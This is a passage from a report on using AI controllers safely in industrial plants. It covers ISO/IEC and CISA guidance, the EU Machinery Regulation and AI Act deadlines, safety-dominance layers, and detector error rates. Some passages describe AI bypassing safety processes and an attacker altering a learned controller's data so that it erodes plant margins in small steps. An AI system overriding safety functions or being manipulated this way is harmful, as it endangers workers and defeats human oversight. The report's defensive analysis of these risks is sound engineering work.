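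The extra document grew out of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469. This technical report covers three situations:

- AI inside a safety function
- a conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control
- AI as a tool for developing safety functions

A safety-dominance rule belongs to the second situation. The learned controller doesn't have to meet the standard for safety software, as long as the conventional function supplies all the protection the owner claims. TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements.

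The TS 22440 series covers the same three situations in more detail. It will include the requirements that the IEC draft relies on, a part with guidance and a part with examples. Voting on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Until the series and the new IEC 61508 are both in force, a company that wants to use class II software in a safety function has no settled international standard to follow, but one that keeps its safety layer conventional can work with existing standards.

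### Government guidance for plant operators

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Britain and Germany, published joint advice for critical infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Under its four principles, owners should understand the risks of AI, decide whether a plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes (also reported in CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI*, 2025).

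The web version of CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* names two risks relevant to a safety-dominance rule. The first is model drift, in which a model gradually stops matching the plant. Drift in the learned controller leaves the safety layer's guarantee intact but may increase the number of demands on that layer, while drift in a model that an action gate uses to make predictions could invalidate the guarantee. The second risk is that AI bypasses a safety process, which the no-bypass condition is meant to prevent. The guidance is advisory and does not change legal requirements.

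### Machinery and AI law in the European Union

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive. Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Driven Safety Systems* that it allows AI-based technology to perform safety functions. As adopted in 2023, however, the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It also requires control systems with such behaviour to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. A deterministic layer with final control over the motors is a natural way to meet that requirement, although the regulation does not prescribe one.

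The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, and lawmakers have recently delayed them. A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. As Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, there are now two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the uses listed in Annex III, including safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
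| AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives the EU's standards committees time to finish technical standards. A company that follows those standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation, so machine builders need to check both laws. The 2028 date does not settle every AI question about a machine, because the Machinery Regulation's own date comes first.

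A learned controller may count as a safety component under the AI Act even if it performs no safety function. The definition adopted in 2024 covers parts that perform a safety function and parts whose failure would endanger people or property. An unprotected controller on a hazardous tank could therefore qualify even if its only job were to save energy. The safety case would help an owner argue that the controller's failure does not endanger anyone by itself, but this argument is limited because the override layer can fail too. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Omnibus clarified the Act's scope, so owners need the amended text and probably legal advice.

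### Should the safety layer contain learned components?

In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) argues that autonomous systems should "never become both optimizer and protector". Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, accepts AI in control as long as people can limit, monitor, validate and override it. Koelemij treats protection differently because its purpose is to work when control has failed.

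Koelemij also warns that an attacker who alters a learned system's data or objective could make it move set points, delay maintenance and change alarm priorities in small steps that each look reasonable, until the plant has little margin left. Koelemij concludes that AI should have no power to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or modify shutdown logic, and that protection layers must stay deterministic, independently validated and separate from adaptive software.

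The argument for separation is strong, but it does not exclude all learned components. A company could train a second network to detect danger, freeze its weights and run it on hardware that the learned controller cannot reach. That network would then be the protector, separate from the controller that does the optimising. To exclude it, Koelemij also needs the claim that nobody can validate it well enough. This claim is persuasive for a tank or a pressure vessel, because a cheap sensor and a simple comparison detect the danger better.

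The case for learned components is stronger where no conventional sensor can detect the danger. Di Paco and colleagues built a prototype around a lathe and a robot arm to address hazards such as removed guards and people in the wrong area, for which manufacturers often rely on warnings in the manual. Cameras and radio tags track the people and parts, and an AI module can stop the machines. An imperfect detector may well be better than a printed warning, even if it would be no improvement on a verified trip.

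The prototype is more conventional than its title suggests. Its AI module applies written rules, such as raising an alarm if the lathe is on in automatic mode with its door open. The prototype uses machine learning mainly in the camera software that recognises people. The lathe's conventional safety PLC also monitors the module, and stops the machines if the module's signal disappears or its two output channels differ.

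Di Paco and colleagues argue that combining cameras with radio tags reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. A simple combination can't do both. Suppose each detector misses 5 percent of dangers and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of safe situations, and their errors are independent:

| Rule for stopping the machine | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 2% |
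| Stop if either detector sees danger | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Stop only if both see danger | 9.75% | 0.04% |

A safety function would normally use the "either" rule and accept more unnecessary stops. The true miss rate would probably be higher than 0.25 percent, because a metal cabinet might block both the camera's view and the radio signal.

One compromise is to let the learned detector add trips but never cancel or delay one. If T is the conventional trip condition and L is the detector's alarm, the layer trips when T or L is true. The safety theorem still holds, because starting the fallback early never takes a plant out of the recoverable set. As long as the fallback is harmless when there is no emergency, a bad detector can only reduce production.

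The compromise fails if the owner starts to rely on the detector. In the prototype, the robot can enter its collaborative mode, in which it works close to people, only while the AI supervision is active. Failing to detect a person is then more dangerous than before, because without the detector the robot would not have been in that mode. The same problem arises if an owner removes a fence because a camera now monitors the area. In both cases, the safety case has to justify the protection the detector provides.

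Testing can support a modest claim of that kind. By the 3/n rule, showing that a detector misses fewer than one danger in 10 takes about 30 trials without a miss, and showing fewer than one in 100 takes about 300. A company could stage that many, but the trials would have to resemble the real variety of people, clothing, lighting and obstructions. To show fewer than one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trials, and it would have to repeat them whenever it retrained the detector.
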